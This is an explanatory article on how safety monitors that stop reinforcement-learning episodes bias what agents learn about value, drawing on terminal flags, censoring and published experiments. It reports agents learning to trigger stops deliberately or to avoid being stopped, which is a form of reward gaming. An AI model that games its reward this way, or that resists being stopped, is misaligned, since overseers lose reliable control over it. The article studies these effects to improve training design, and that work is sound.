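# How ending episodes for safety changes what a reinforcement-learning agent learns about value

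## Rewards, values and a monitor that can end the episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying things and receiving numerical scores for the results. Trial and error can do damage when the program controls a real machine, such as a robot, so some developers train it under a monitor, a program or person that checks what the learner could do next and can end the attempt when no acceptable action remains. Ending the attempt prevents immediate harm, but the learner must then estimate the value of situations without seeing what would have followed.

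### Agents, rewards and values

The learner is called the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. A *state* describes the situation at one moment; for a robot, it might include position, speed and battery charge. In each state the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a single number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which may assign each state one action or probabilities for several. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as the end of a game or a robot's arrival at its charger, after which the agent begins again.

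Textbooks call this arrangement a Markov decision process, or MDP, and assume that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. This assumption can fail if the description of the state leaves something out. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) gives the example of a robot that has only its current camera image. Two identical images may go with different speeds, so the same action leads to different places.

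A reward scores only one step, so it is a poor guide on its own. Bista gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage. It earns the most immediate reward by hovering over a crowd of users, but when its battery is low it should leave to recharge. The agent should therefore maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Designers often shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, where a reward k steps later is multiplied by γ^k and γ = 1 means no discounting. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

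In the same overview, 1 − γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. Discounting then means expecting an ending that is equally likely in every state. A monitor also ends episodes, but it does so in particular states and for safety.

The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. (An icy bend is worth more to a driver who brakes early.) The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the value of whatever follows it:

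V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, r the reward on the next step, s′ the state after that, and E the average over random outcomes and the policy's choices. The same overview gives the example of a corridor of three squares that leads to a goal, where entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. If γ = 0.9 and the agent walks straight to the goal, the square beside the goal has value 1, and the square before it has value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The goal itself has value 0 because no reward can follow once the episode is over, a convention that is harmless for a goal.

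### Learning from whole episodes and from single steps

An agent starts without these values and has to estimate them from experience. In Monte Carlo learning, the agent waits until the episode ends, adds up the rewards that followed each visited state, and moves its estimate for that state a little toward the total. In temporal-difference learning, it learns from one recorded step at a time, moving its estimate for s toward r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is its current estimate for the next state. Correcting one estimate with another is called *bootstrapping*.

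Whole-episode returns are unbiased estimates of the policy's value, but they are noisy because each depends on many chance events. Single-step targets vary less and are available before the episode ends, but an error in the estimate for s′ carries over into the estimate for s.

*Reinforcement Learning* traces a learner in the corridor that starts with every estimate at 0 and moves each one all the way to its target. The first episode raises only the estimate for the square beside the goal, to 1. The second raises the next square's to 0.9, and the third raises the farthest square's to 0.81. Value spreads backward one square per episode, and an error would spread the same way. The value the learner assigns to the state where an episode was cut off will therefore eventually affect its estimates for the states that lead there.

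Much of the later argument depends on differences between three kinds of algorithm. Q-learning keeps an estimate for each state-action pair. After every step, it moves that estimate toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, whether or not the agent then takes that action. It can therefore learn from old records, including those from a different policy. Sarsa instead uses the action the agent actually takes next (the name stands for state, action, reward, state, action). Its estimates therefore include the reward lost through the agent's own random exploration, which, as Bista notes, often makes it more conservative in risky surroundings. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's action probabilities directly, raising them for actions that turned out better than the policy's average in that state and lowering them for actions that turned out worse. Many of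 these methods also learn a value estimate to serve as that average.

### The stopping rule

Some safety limits can be breached occasionally as long as the average stays low, but others must never be breached. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of robot torque limits, where a single excess can irreversibly damage the hardware. Such limits must hold even during training, when the agent still knows very little, so penalties that the agent learns from only by failing repeatedly come too late.

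Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, set out a monitor for such limits. Each action in each state has a safety cost between 0 and 1, and each moment has a limit that the cost may not exceed. Nobody knows the true costs in advance, so the monitor works with an estimate and a margin of error wide enough to contain the truth with high probability. At every step it proceeds as follows:

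1. It receives the state that the agent has reached and the actions open to the agent there.
2. It adds the margin of error to each action's estimated cost and strikes out every action for which the sum exceeds the limit.
3. If any action remains, the agent chooses among those left and the run goes on.
4. If none remains, the monitor ends the episode, and the agent starts a new one from a safe initial state.

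Suppose the limit is 0.1. If every action has a true cost of 0.5, the list is empty, as it should be. But an action with an estimated cost of 0.05 and a margin of 0.2 is also excluded, because the total of 0.25 is over the limit, even though the action is probably harmless. Margins are wide early in training, when data are scarce, and Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor will then often stop runs in which viable actions remain.

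The monitor ends the episode before any harm occurs. Wachi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that ends the episode just after a violation, and theirs is plainly safer. The drawback for learning is that the run records only the monitor's forecast instead of an actual violation, and nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. The designer also has to decide what value the learner should assign to such an ending, such as zero, a penalty or an estimate of what would have followed.

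### Shields, stop buttons, supervisors and permissions

A *shield* is a monitor that uses a model of the environment to block or overrule unsafe actions. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute each action's risk as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield rules out actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, which their sample code sets at a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. A pre-shield gives the agent only the remaining actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safer one, such as braking.

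When no action passes the safety check, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield permits the least risky actions and continues the episode, so the agent observes what follows. Ending the episode in this situation is therefore a design choice. Wachi and colleagues do end it, and they regard their method as a variant of shielding.

The shortened list reaches the learning algorithm as an *action mask*, which marks each action yes or no. Masks also have more routine uses. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses one in a paint-shop scheduling problem to rule out storing a car in a full buffer lane or fetching one from an empty lane. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) notes that people can write masks by hand or train a model to produce them. Either way, the agent learns nothing about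 the masked action itself. In policy-gradient training, the action's probability is practically zero, and according to *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) no gradient flows for it, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

Emergency stops on machines use simpler rules. The industrial humanoid in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) halts when someone breaks a light curtain or presses the stop button, without any comparison of candidate actions. It then stands balanced and still until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged the stop by hand. Such stops can come at any time. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists people entering the area, system faults, lost communication and an operator's decision among the causes. Some of these are related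 to what the robot was doing, but a dropped radio link may not be.

A robot can also treat halting as one of several fallbacks. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot with no admissible action tries these in order until one succeeds: brake, back up to the last state that had an admissible action, search a larger set of plans, call a human. The paper recommends that developers report how often the robot uses each fallback, because "a system that is safe only because it stops constantly is not useful".

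Human supervisors can act as the monitor. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a method in which a robot asks a person to take over when a state is novel (several copies of its policy disagree about what to do) or risky. Risk here means the estimated probability of failing the task, not of physical harm. The thresholds depend on how much supervision the developers can provide, and the robot regains control once its choices match the supervisor's and the risk has fallen. The run continues under the person's control, but if the developers discard the supervised stretch from the training data, the agent's record ends at the takeover, as it would if the episode had been stopped.

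The same structure can arise with a *language-model agent*, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. Developers can place a permission check between the model and that software to compare each command with a list of permitted ones. If the check refuses every command the agent could issue at that point and the session then closes, the stopping rule has ended the run, with permissions in place of safety costs. *VAM* (2026) reports a similar case from training language models on chess, in which a model that picks a move outside the currently allowed set incurs a fixed penalty and the run ends. That model could have prevented the ending by picking another move, whereas an agent at a safety stop in the strict sense has no action that would help and could only have avoided the stop by acting differently earlier.

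### How monitors differ

Monitors differ in what they observe. Pranger and Könighofer's shields keep only the features of the state that matter for safety. A monitor that cannot observe the full state can track every state that is still possible, as in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025). Observations may also arrive late, and in *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) adapts the classical shield to handle such delays. A monitor can also observe things missing from the agent's records, as when an experienced supervisor stops a robot because of a wobble that no sensor logged.

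Monitors also don't all stop in the same state every time. A shield computed once before training gives a fixed verdict, but Wachi and colleagues' monitor changes its verdicts as its margins of error shrink, so a state that ended runs early in training may be allowed later. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and keeps adapting the shield to newly generated data. The verdict can also depend on what happened earlier in the same run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) constructs a case in which an action is safe to allow only if the agent took a certain other action earlier. These differences matter because the learner gets examples of what lies beyond a doubtful state only if the monitor sometimes lets a run continue through it.

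Systems differ most in what they log. Wachi and colleagues store the last state and action, the state in which the stop occurred, and a penalty in place of the ordinary reward. They also rewrite the stored records as the cost estimates improve. The robot ladder just described saves the full window of observations when it calls for human help. To reconstruct a stop, an analyst would need at least a note that the monitor caused it, because a record marked only "episode over" makes a safety stop look like a finished task. The candidate actions, their estimated costs and the limit in force at the time would also help.

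### Censoring

Medical statisticians have long dealt with patients who drop out before their outcome is known. A clinic might give a drug to 100 patients to find out how many survive a year. Of the 60 with a mild form of the disease, 54 survive, and of the 40 with a severe form, 20 survive, so the true survival rate is 74%. But half of the severe patients become too ill to travel and stop coming, and the clinic never learns what happened to them. If they survive at the same rate as the severe patients who stayed, the clinic sees 54 + 10 = 64 survivors among the remaining 80 patients and reports a survival rate of 80%.

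Losing track of a case before its outcome is known is called *censoring*. A study can sometimes correct for it. A clinic that recorded each patient's severity at the start can find the survival rate within each severity group (90% and 50%), combine the two in their original proportions, and recover the overall rate of 74%. This method fails if the clinic never recorded severity, or if the severe patients who left were the ones nearest to death. In either case the censoring is *informative*, meaning that it is still related to the unseen outcome after the analyst has adjusted for everything on record.

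A safety monitor reacts to signs of danger, so the runs it stops are more like the clinic's sickest patients than a random sample. If the monitor reacts only to features that are also in the log, the learner can correct for the stops by grouping runs with similar features, as the clinic that recorded severity could. If the monitor reacts to an unlogged wobble, whether a run was stopped is related to its outcome in a way that regrouping the records can't correct.

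The parallel is limited because a patient who leaves the study still lives or dies afterwards, whereas a stopped run has no continuation. We can treat the stop as a real ending if we want to know how much reward the agent will collect with the monitor permanently in place. But to estimate what the route would be worth if no one intervened, we are missing the part that the monitor cut off.

### Two routes

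We can test these ideas on a small example. At the start of each run, an agent chooses between two routes, and rewards are not discounted. Route A always gives a reward of 8.5. Route B gives a reward of 10 in 80% of runs. In the other 20%, the agent reaches a state m without collecting any reward, and the monitor always stops the run there.

Had the run gone on from m, it would have paid 8 nine times in ten. One time in ten it would have done harm that costs 20. The *continuation value* of m, meaning the value the agent would have obtained after the stop had the episode run on, is therefore

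0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.2 − 2 = 5.2

On average, 800 of every 1,000 runs on route B finish with a reward of 10 and 200 stop at m. About 180 of those 200 would have ended well, with a reward of 8, and about 20 would have ended in harm. The agent's records include neither outcome, and another 1,000 runs would only add more rewards of 10 and more runs that stop at m. Whether the learner values route B above or below route A's 8.5 depends on the value it assigns to m.

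## The value a learner records after a stop

### Two values for one route

Which value the learner should assign to m depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose the developers intend to keep the monitor running after training. Runs that reach m will then go on ending there without reward, and route B brings in an average of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

This is route B's *value with the monitor*, the expected reward when the monitor stays in place and its stops count as real endings. Route A pays 8.5, so the agent should take A. But suppose the monitor is a technician who attends only the training. After that, runs will continue through m, and route B is worth

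0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5.2 = 9.04

Route B's *value without the monitor*, the expected reward if nothing stopped the episodes, is 9.04, and by this measure B is the better route. That figure already includes the harm, which would occur in 2% of runs and reduce the reward by 20 each time. A developer who would not accept that harm for any reward should not choose routes by this average.

Statisticians call an estimate biased if it differs on average from the quantity it is meant to estimate, so whether a learner's estimate for route B is biased depends on which quantity that is. If the learner settles on 8, its estimate is unbiased for the value with the monitor but 1.04 too low for the value without it.

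Researchers have worked with both. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) treats an outside party's power to end the episode as part of the problem the agent has to solve. The paper argues that avoiding termination and collecting reward are aligned goals, though they may seem to conflict, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more. This reasoning favours route A, but it holds only as long as further steps add more reward than they take away.

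Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues drew the same distinction in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) for episodes that end when time runs out. If the limit is part of the task, rewards after it don't count, and the agent should be able to observe how much time is left. Given that information, their simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. It would then have fallen over, but that didn't matter because the episode had ended. If the limit exists only to keep training episodes short, the same leap is a mistake because the robot is supposed to keep hopping.

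For a monitor, the corresponding test is whether it will still be there when the agent is in use. It may still be there but in a different version. For example, the final version of Wachi and colleagues' monitor may let runs continue through m where an early version stopped them. The early stops are then not real endings for the finished agent, even though it still has a monitor.

### The terminal flag

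In most software this choice comes down to one mark on the recorded step. The Q-learning target from the previous section, written out with that mark, is

y = r + γ(1 − d) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s′, a′) is the learner's current estimate of the value of taking action a′ in the next state s′, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The *terminal flag* d is 1 if the step ended the episode for good and 0 otherwise. The learner bootstraps from s′ when d = 0. When d = 1, the second term is zero, so the target is just the reward on that step.

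Leaving the flag out is a common bug. Bista warns that the learner then learns "fake continuation values" for time after the episode has ended, and offers a short test program that checks whether the target on every terminal step equals the reward. The test only confirms that the code applies the flag, so a program that marks every safety stop as terminal will pass even if the developers wanted a different value recorded for those stops.

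The opposite mistake is to set the flag when the task could have gone on. Older versions of Gym, a widely used library of training environments, returned a single "done" signal for every kind of ending, and programmers often used it as d. *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for Gym's successor, Gymnasium, calls this incorrect. Since version 0.26, the library has returned two signals. *Termination* means that the episode reached an end included in the environment's definition, and *truncation* means that a condition outside that definition cut it off. Only termination should set d to 1. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for these calculations, follows the same rule. It uses a next-state value of zero at a termination and a user-supplied continuation value at a truncation.

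It isn't obvious whether a safety stop should count as termination or truncation, and Gymnasium accepts either. It lists a robot falling down as termination and a robot going out of bounds as truncation. A monitor's limits are a kind of bounds, which suggests truncation. But a developer who will never run the robot without its monitor could reasonably treat the monitor as part of the environment and choose termination.

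### Three ways to record the stop at m

For the two routes, γ is 1 and the step into m brings no reward. If the developers set the terminal flag and add nothing to the target, the target for that step is 0. The learner then values route B at 8, which is exactly its value with the monitor, and prefers A. The learner can work out this value from its own records.

Many designers also attach a penalty to the stop. If they choose 20, the cost of the harm that the monitor is there to prevent, route B comes out at

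0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = 4

The learner now treats all 200 stops in 1,000 runs as though harm had followed, when it would have followed in about 20 of them. The resulting value, 4, matches neither of the two values. A penalty can still be sensible if the stop itself is a burden, for instance because someone has to walk over and restart the robot, but then its size should reflect that burden. With the current rewards, the penalty only widens A's lead from 0.5 to 4.5. If route A gave a reward of 6, the penalty would reverse the choice, because the learner would choose B if its value were 8 but reject it if its value were 4.

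The third possibility is to treat the stop like a time limit, by leaving d at 0 and bootstrapping from m. Route B is then worth 8 + 0.2 × V(m), where V(m) is the learner's estimate for the best action at m. If V(m) is 5.2, the learner values B at 9.04, which is B's correct value without the monitor. The learner will prefer B to A whenever V(m) is above 2.5.

The estimate for m is unreliable because a learner improves its estimate for a state by using steps that lead out of it, and no recorded step leads out of m. If the learner keeps its values in a table, the entry for m keeps its starting value. A starting value of 0 gives route B a value of 8, the same as the terminal flag does. Programmers sometimes start with high values to encourage exploration, and a starting value of 10 would give route B a value of 10 however long training lasted. A neural network doesn't keep a separate entry for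 each state, so its estimate for m shifts as it learns about states that look similar. Most of those states belong to runs that finished with a reward of 10, so the network may well give m a similar value. Taking the maximum over actions adds to the risk of overestimating m, because the highest of several untested estimates is likely to be too high.

Pardo and colleagues had good results with bootstrapping at time limits, though their success may not carry over to safety stops. One test used a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move had a reward of -1, and episodes started from a random square and lasted at most three steps. A Q-learner that treated the time limit as a real ending always headed for the nearest goal. One that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the larger goal from everywhere, including squares more than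 three steps away. In another test, a bootstrapping agent controlling a simulated hopping robot trained in episodes of 200 steps and learned to keep hopping for at least a million.

In the grid, a time limit may cut off one episode in a given square, but other episodes start in that square or pass through it and continue, so the learner has data on what comes next. Pardo and colleagues say their method is valid for any cause of early ending but needs reliable predictions for the last state, and they recommend random starting states as a way to get them. A monitor that always stops runs at m prevents the learner from collecting the data that would make the prediction reliable. Starting runs at m would not help while the monitor is on, and with the monitor off it would put the robot in the situation the monitor is meant to prevent.

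*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that reuses values from other episodes. It works from records of robots handling objects, in which attempts that ran out of time look the same as failed ones. Counting both as failures makes the policy look worse than it is. The method first values the states in successful episodes. If a state in a timed-out episode closely resembles one of those, the method gives it the more favourable value and uses that value to update the states before it. An episode with no such state keeps its pessimistic value. A run stopped at m could get a value this way only from states near m, and it is doubtful that those states resemble m closely enough, because the monitor let runs continue from them but not from m.

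Developers could also throw the stopped episodes away, but that distorts the estimate for route B in another way.

### When zero is a penalty and when it is a bonus

A value of zero after a stop is neutral only if the rewards the agent would otherwise have expected balance out to zero. If those rewards are positive on balance, stopping is a loss for the agent, and if they are negative, it is a gain.

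*DeepMimic* (2018) deliberately gave simulated characters zero reward for the rest of an episode after a stop. The characters learned movements from examples, and the program stopped an episode as soon as a body part such as the torso or head touched the ground. This discouraged falling without an explicit penalty. It also kept the training data from filling up with early attempts in which the character struggled on the floor.

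The same effect can be unwelcome. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, isolated it in a simulated lunar lander. They further trained an existing policy while a simulated supervisor could press an emergency stop. In this test the added reward was always zero, so a stop carried no penalty and the policy should not have changed. But the program marked each stop as terminal, and the agent learned to avoid stops, while its rate of successful landings collapsed. Ending an episode cut off the rewards for staying close to the original policy, and this loss outweighed everything else.

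Pronovost and colleagues therefore record a stop as a truncation. Their target is −e + γV(s′), where e is 1 if the supervisor stopped the episode and 0 otherwise, so a stop lowers the target by 1 but the target still includes the value of continuing. In most of their tests, the supervisor reacts to an action that is much worse than the best one available. Other runs can reach similar states by better actions and continue from there, which provides some data for estimating V(s′), but there are no such runs at m.

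Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step and is 12 steps from its charger, so driving there is worth −12. A ledge where the monitor always stops the run is three steps away. If the learner records zero after the stop, driving to the ledge is worth −3, and the agent will head for the ledge. The charger becomes the better destination only if the stop carries a penalty of more than 9. Negative per-step rewards are a popular way to teach an agent to finish quickly, but combined with a terminal flag they can teach it to trigger a stop as soon as possible.

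Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly and always maximises expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing more and takes no further action, and show that for such an agent this is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided that some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting every reward from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 is enough to switch the agent from avoiding death to seeking it. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, but it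 can when episodes end, because the agent then stops receiving the constant.

In imitation learning, the effect distorted comparisons between algorithms. An imitation learner receives examples of good behaviour instead of rewards and infers a reward function, whose sign may depend on a programming detail. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents two small tasks that expose this, adapted from an example by Kostrikov and colleagues (2018). In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep the episode going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end it immediately.

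Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of the same algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), on both tasks. Two of them matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−, because they prolonged episodes in both. If they had been tested only on a task where the goal is to last longer, they would have looked like excellent imitators. The third implementation shortened episodes in both tasks and succeeded only in EarlyTerm−.

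*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the same pattern in larger tasks. With positive learned rewards, the agent failed every task, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When an episode could also end in other ways, as in the GoToDoor task, agents with negative rewards ended episodes sooner but succeeded less often.

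*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* (Kobayashi, 2023) proposes a remedy for ordinary reinforcement learning. When an episode ends, the learning target is r + γV(s′) − U, the bootstrapped value minus a non-negative amount U, so the ending never looks better than carrying on. U shrinks as the agent's situation at the ending becomes steadier, to avoid discouraging the agent from harmless endings.

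He tested this on a simulated double pendulum that the agent has to keep upright, once with the usual positive rewards and once with 10 subtracted from every reward. With one of his two learning algorithms, recording zero after a fall gave an average score of about 8,660 with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones, because the negative rewards led the agent to fall over at once. His own target gave about 9,360 and 8,130. Bootstrapping through the ending with no deduction gave about 9,360 and 6,440 with this algorithm, but only about 1,030 and 61 with the other, which relies more directly on the estimate for the last state.

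His test on a physical robot is closer to a safety stop. The robot, a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar, had to learn to swing. Its reward was negative at every step, and a run ended if any motor drew more than one ampere. When the learner recorded zero after such a stop, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. When it bootstrapped with no deduction, the robot kept running into the stop without reducing its current, because the reward did not depend on current. It learned to swing only with the intentional underestimate. Each method had only three training runs, but the failure with zero is expected, because zero is higher than any sum of negative rewards.

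Kobayashi calls the zero an overestimate, which is true if the learner is meant to estimate the value without the stop. Zero was accurate as the value with the monitor, because the robot incurred no more penalties once the current limit ended the run. Rushing to the limit maximised the robot's reward, and the problem was a reward that made being switched off the best available outcome. The deduction compensates for such a reward, but it produces neither the value with the stop nor the value without it, and choosing its size takes judgement. With one of the algorithms, his method did slightly worse than a plain zero on one simulated task with sparse rewards, where the agent had to spin an object with a finger.

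The sign can also change within the two-route example. The continuation value of m is positive because, without the monitor, harm would follow in only one of ten stopped cases. If harm would follow in half of them, the continuation value would be 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−20) = −6, and recording zero would overestimate it. The sign changes when the chance of harm is about 29%. So when developers want the value without the monitor, zero is too low for situations that an overcautious monitor stops and too high for those that a precise monitor stops.

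### When the run resumes after a recovery

Sometimes a run continues after the learner records an ending. In *reset-free* training, a second controller takes over when something goes wrong, brings the robot back to a usable state and returns control to the agent, so people don't have to carry the robot back to the start. The learner's records then include what happened after the interruption, and the developers have to decide how to use them.

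In *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), one controller practises the task and another takes the robot back towards the starting states. If the learner counts each switch between them as an ending, its value for a state falls according to how often switches happen there. That frequency depends on both controllers, whose behaviour keeps changing. Patil and colleagues therefore treat a switch like a time limit and keep bootstrapping, so that the targets stay consistent.

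In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) studied interruptions that take up time. They trained a one-tenth-scale model racing car to drive fast on a slippery track. The reward at each step was the car's speed, minus a collision penalty proportional to the speed just before impact. After a collision, a fixed controller backed the car away from the wall and returned control to the agent once the car had gone 30 steps without touching anything. These interruptions come after a collision, so they are not safety stops in the sense used here, but a recovery controller that took over before the harm would raise the same problem of what value the learner should record.

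The usual practice is to mark the collision as terminal. Since driving resumes a few seconds later, this leaves out all the reward that the car goes on to earn. Honda and colleagues call the missing amount the "hidden collision penalty", because it acts as a cost that nobody wrote into the reward. For a given state and action it equals

E[ γ^(τc + τres) · V(s_rec) ]

where τc is the number of steps up to and including the collision, τres is the number of steps that the recovery takes, and V(s_rec) is the value of the state in which the agent resumes driving.

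The penalty grows as recovery gets faster. Suppose γ is 0.99, the car is one step from a collision, and the state after recovery is worth 20. In one of the simulations, the average recovery took 38 steps, about two seconds. The terminal target then omits 0.99^39 × 20, or about 13.5. If recovery took 200 steps, discounting would reduce the omitted amount to about 2.7. The terminal target is the same in both cases, but the true value is higher when the car gets going again sooner, so a faster recovery controller increases the target's error.

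ReBound treats the action that caused the collision and the whole recovery as one long step. If this step lasts L = 1 + τres ordinary steps, the target is

y = r + γ^L · max Q(s_rec, a′)

Recovery earns no reward, so apart from the explicit penalty, a collision lowers the value only by delaying later rewards. In the example with 38 steps of recovery, this delay lowers the value by about 6.3 compared with an instantaneous recovery. The time-out treatment of Patil and colleagues, carried over to this setting, corresponds to L = 1. It counts recovery as instantaneous, so the value is not reduced for the delay.

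Honda and colleagues combined their target with *reward centring*, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. In a task that never ends, all the values contain a large common part. For example, an average reward of 0.2 per step with γ = 0.99 adds 20 to the value of every state, which makes it hard to learn the small differences that matter for choosing an action. When a long step spans several ordinary steps, the method subtracts the average once for each of them, suitably discounted.

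The comparison used three simulated tracks and TD-MPC2, a learning algorithm that plans a few steps ahead with a learned model. Each treatment had five training runs per track. Every trained agent was then tested from ten starting positions, and each test ended at the first collision or after 500 steps. The table gives the average return and, in brackets, the share of tests that ended in a collision.

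| Treatment of a collision | LabTrack-Sim | MoscowRaceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 52.9 (0.70) | 136.3 (0.87) | 161.9 (0.73) |
| Time-out | 11.1 (1.00) | 84.5 (1.00) | 52.7 (1.00) |
| ReBound | 139.7 (0.03) | 234.8 (0.30) | 220.7 (0.33) |
| ReBound's target without centring | 47.4 (0.50) | 130.6 (0.97) | 83.9 (0.93) |
| Terminal with centring | 18.2 (0.23) | 110.7 (0.73) | 118.9 (0.63) |

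With the time-out treatment, every test ended in a collision. Honda and colleagues explain that the agent drove too aggressively because it lost nothing from recovery except the explicit penalty. Bootstrapping after an interruption is therefore no safer than a terminal flag if it leaves out the time the interruption takes.

The difference between ReBound and the terminal treatment is harder to interpret. The tests gave no credit for driving after a collision, so they measured something close to what the terminal target estimates. Agents trained on that target still did worse, so ReBound's advantage can't simply come from aiming at the right quantity. Honda and colleagues offer another explanation, based on comparing the two trained learners' value estimates over the same simulated drives. The terminal target dropped almost to zero just before a collision, and the learner smoothed out this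 drop, so its estimates were poor where a fast driver needs them. ReBound's target fell by only about a third at the same point, and the learner followed it more closely. On this account, much of ReBound's benefit comes from having a target that is easier to learn.

They also tested the formula by varying the recovery length in the data. With ReBound's target, the learner kept 80% of the value after a collision when recovery took 30 steps and 31% when it took 640. With the terminal target, the share hardly changed. These results match the direction the formula predicts, but the formula gives a share below 1% at 640 steps, so the learned values were far too high after very long recoveries.

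The improvement appeared only when ReBound's target was combined with centring, which limits what the experiment can show about the target itself. Without centring, the target led to a lower average return than the terminal treatment on all three tracks, and training was unstable. Centring alone reduced collisions, but the agents drove slowly.

ReBound's effect also depended on the learning algorithm. With soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm, ReBound raised the average return from 7.1 to 14.1 on LabTrack-Sim and from 177.4 to 185.6 on MoscowRaceway, but lowered it from 256.5 to 186.8 on Oschersleben. The 256.5, reached with the ordinary terminal target, is higher than any result in the table for that track. Honda and colleagues suggest the algorithms may respond differently because SAC's policy follows the slope of the value estimate directly, while TD-MPC2 uses the estimate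 only at the end of a short plan, but they leave the question open.

On a real track, when driving continued after collisions, the car trained with ReBound averaged 2.0 metres per second and a return of 68, while the car trained with the terminal treatment averaged 1.4 metres per second and a return of 4. Each figure comes from one training run and ten test episodes, whose returns varied widely.

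ReBound also requires that the recovery controller stay the same throughout training and that the car can always recover from a collision. (*SafeExplorer* (2026) adapts policy-gradient training to recovery interventions.) If such a controller took over at m, the learner would have data on what the agent earns after a rescue, so it would learn the value of route B with the recovery controller in place. It would still have no record of the 5.2 that m is worth when nobody intervenes.

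## When stopped episodes mislead the learner

Suppose the agent will be used without the monitor, so the developers want the value without it. For route B that value is 9.04. The learner has to estimate it from records that end wherever the monitor stepped in, and whether it can succeed depends on why the monitor stepped in.

### Ignorable and informative stops

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, study this problem for *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating one policy's value from records that may come from another. Each record is a *trajectory*, a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the analyst sees none of the steps after it breaks off. They write η = 1 if the record contains the next step and η = 0 if it doesn't.

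The missing steps are *ignorable* if η is independent of the next reward and the next state, given the current state, the action and everything recorded earlier. Otherwise they are *informative*, which Wang and colleagues call "nonignorable". This applies the distinction from the clinic example to each step of a run.

If a monitor stops episodes based only on logged features, the stops are therefore ignorable, as long as the log includes the state it judged. Stops triggered by an unlogged wobble are usually informative. The exception is when the logged state and action fully determine the next state and reward. The wobble then adds no information about either, so the stops are ignorable whatever the monitor responds to.

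Analysts can't tell from the records alone which kind of stop they contain, because the evidence would be in the missing part. Wang and colleagues say that analysts have to argue for one kind or the other from knowledge of the setting. Developers of a software monitor are better placed than doctors to do this, since they can read the monitor's code and compare its inputs with the columns of the log. If a human supervisor stops the episodes, developers can only ask the supervisor.

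### Single steps and finished episodes

Suppose for now that the monitor randomly stops half of the runs that reach m. The log keeps every step up to the stop. Of 1,000 runs on route B, 800 finish with a reward of 10, the monitor stops 100 at m, and 100 continue from m and earn 5.2 on average.

A learner that works from single steps combines two separate facts. All 1,000 runs show how often route B leads to m, which is 20% of the time. The 100 runs that went on show that m is worth 5.2. Together these give 8 + 0.2 × 5.2 = 9.04, the correct value. The stops left the learner with fewer examples of what follows m, so its estimate is noisier, but they didn't shift it. (The learner must not also record the 100 stops as endings worth zero, which would halve its estimate for m.)

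A learner that averages the finished episodes gets a different answer:

(800 × 10 + 100 × 5.2) / 900 ≈ 9.47

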